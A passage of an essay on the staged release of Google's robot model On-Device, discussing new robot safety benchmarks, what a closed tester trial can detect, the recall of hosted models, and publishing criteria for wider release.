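In June 2025, the original ASIMOV benchmark existed, but it consisted of questions that a model answers in words. Benchmarks that come much closer to testing what a robot does, *HazardArena*, *LIBERO-Safety*, *ManiGuard* and ASIMOV-Agentic, all appeared in 2026. If Google had published On-Device's weights at launch, integrators would have been retraining the model for months before anyone could run these tests on it.

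But much of that progress came from people working on open models. *HazardArena* and *ManiGuard* both relied on VLAs that researchers could fine-tune themselves. A provider that waits for better tests before releasing its weights therefore benefits from other providers having released theirs. If every provider had waited, the tests would probably have taken longer to arrive.

Early users can find faults that a laboratory misses. If 60 testers each ran a robot for 500 hours, a fault that causes an incident every 1,000 hours would show up about 30 times in the 30,000 total hours, and Google would know whom to warn. Even with no incidents, the $3/n$ upper bound on the incident rate would still be one per 10,000 hours. If testers report what happens, a closed trial of this size is good at catching common faults, but it can't show that serious ones are rare.

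Another advantage of hosting is that the provider can withdraw a faulty model. Even when testers have already downloaded their checkpoints, Google could at least contact them all and refuse to train more copies of the faulty version.

A staged release also needs a planned next stage. NVIDIA has announced one for GR00T 2 but hasn't tied it to a safety result. Google hasn't published what must happen before it opens On-Device to everyone. It could name a safety test to run before and after fine-tuning, and the score at which it would open the model. Integrators could then plan around the access restriction, and outside researchers would know which result to try to reproduce.
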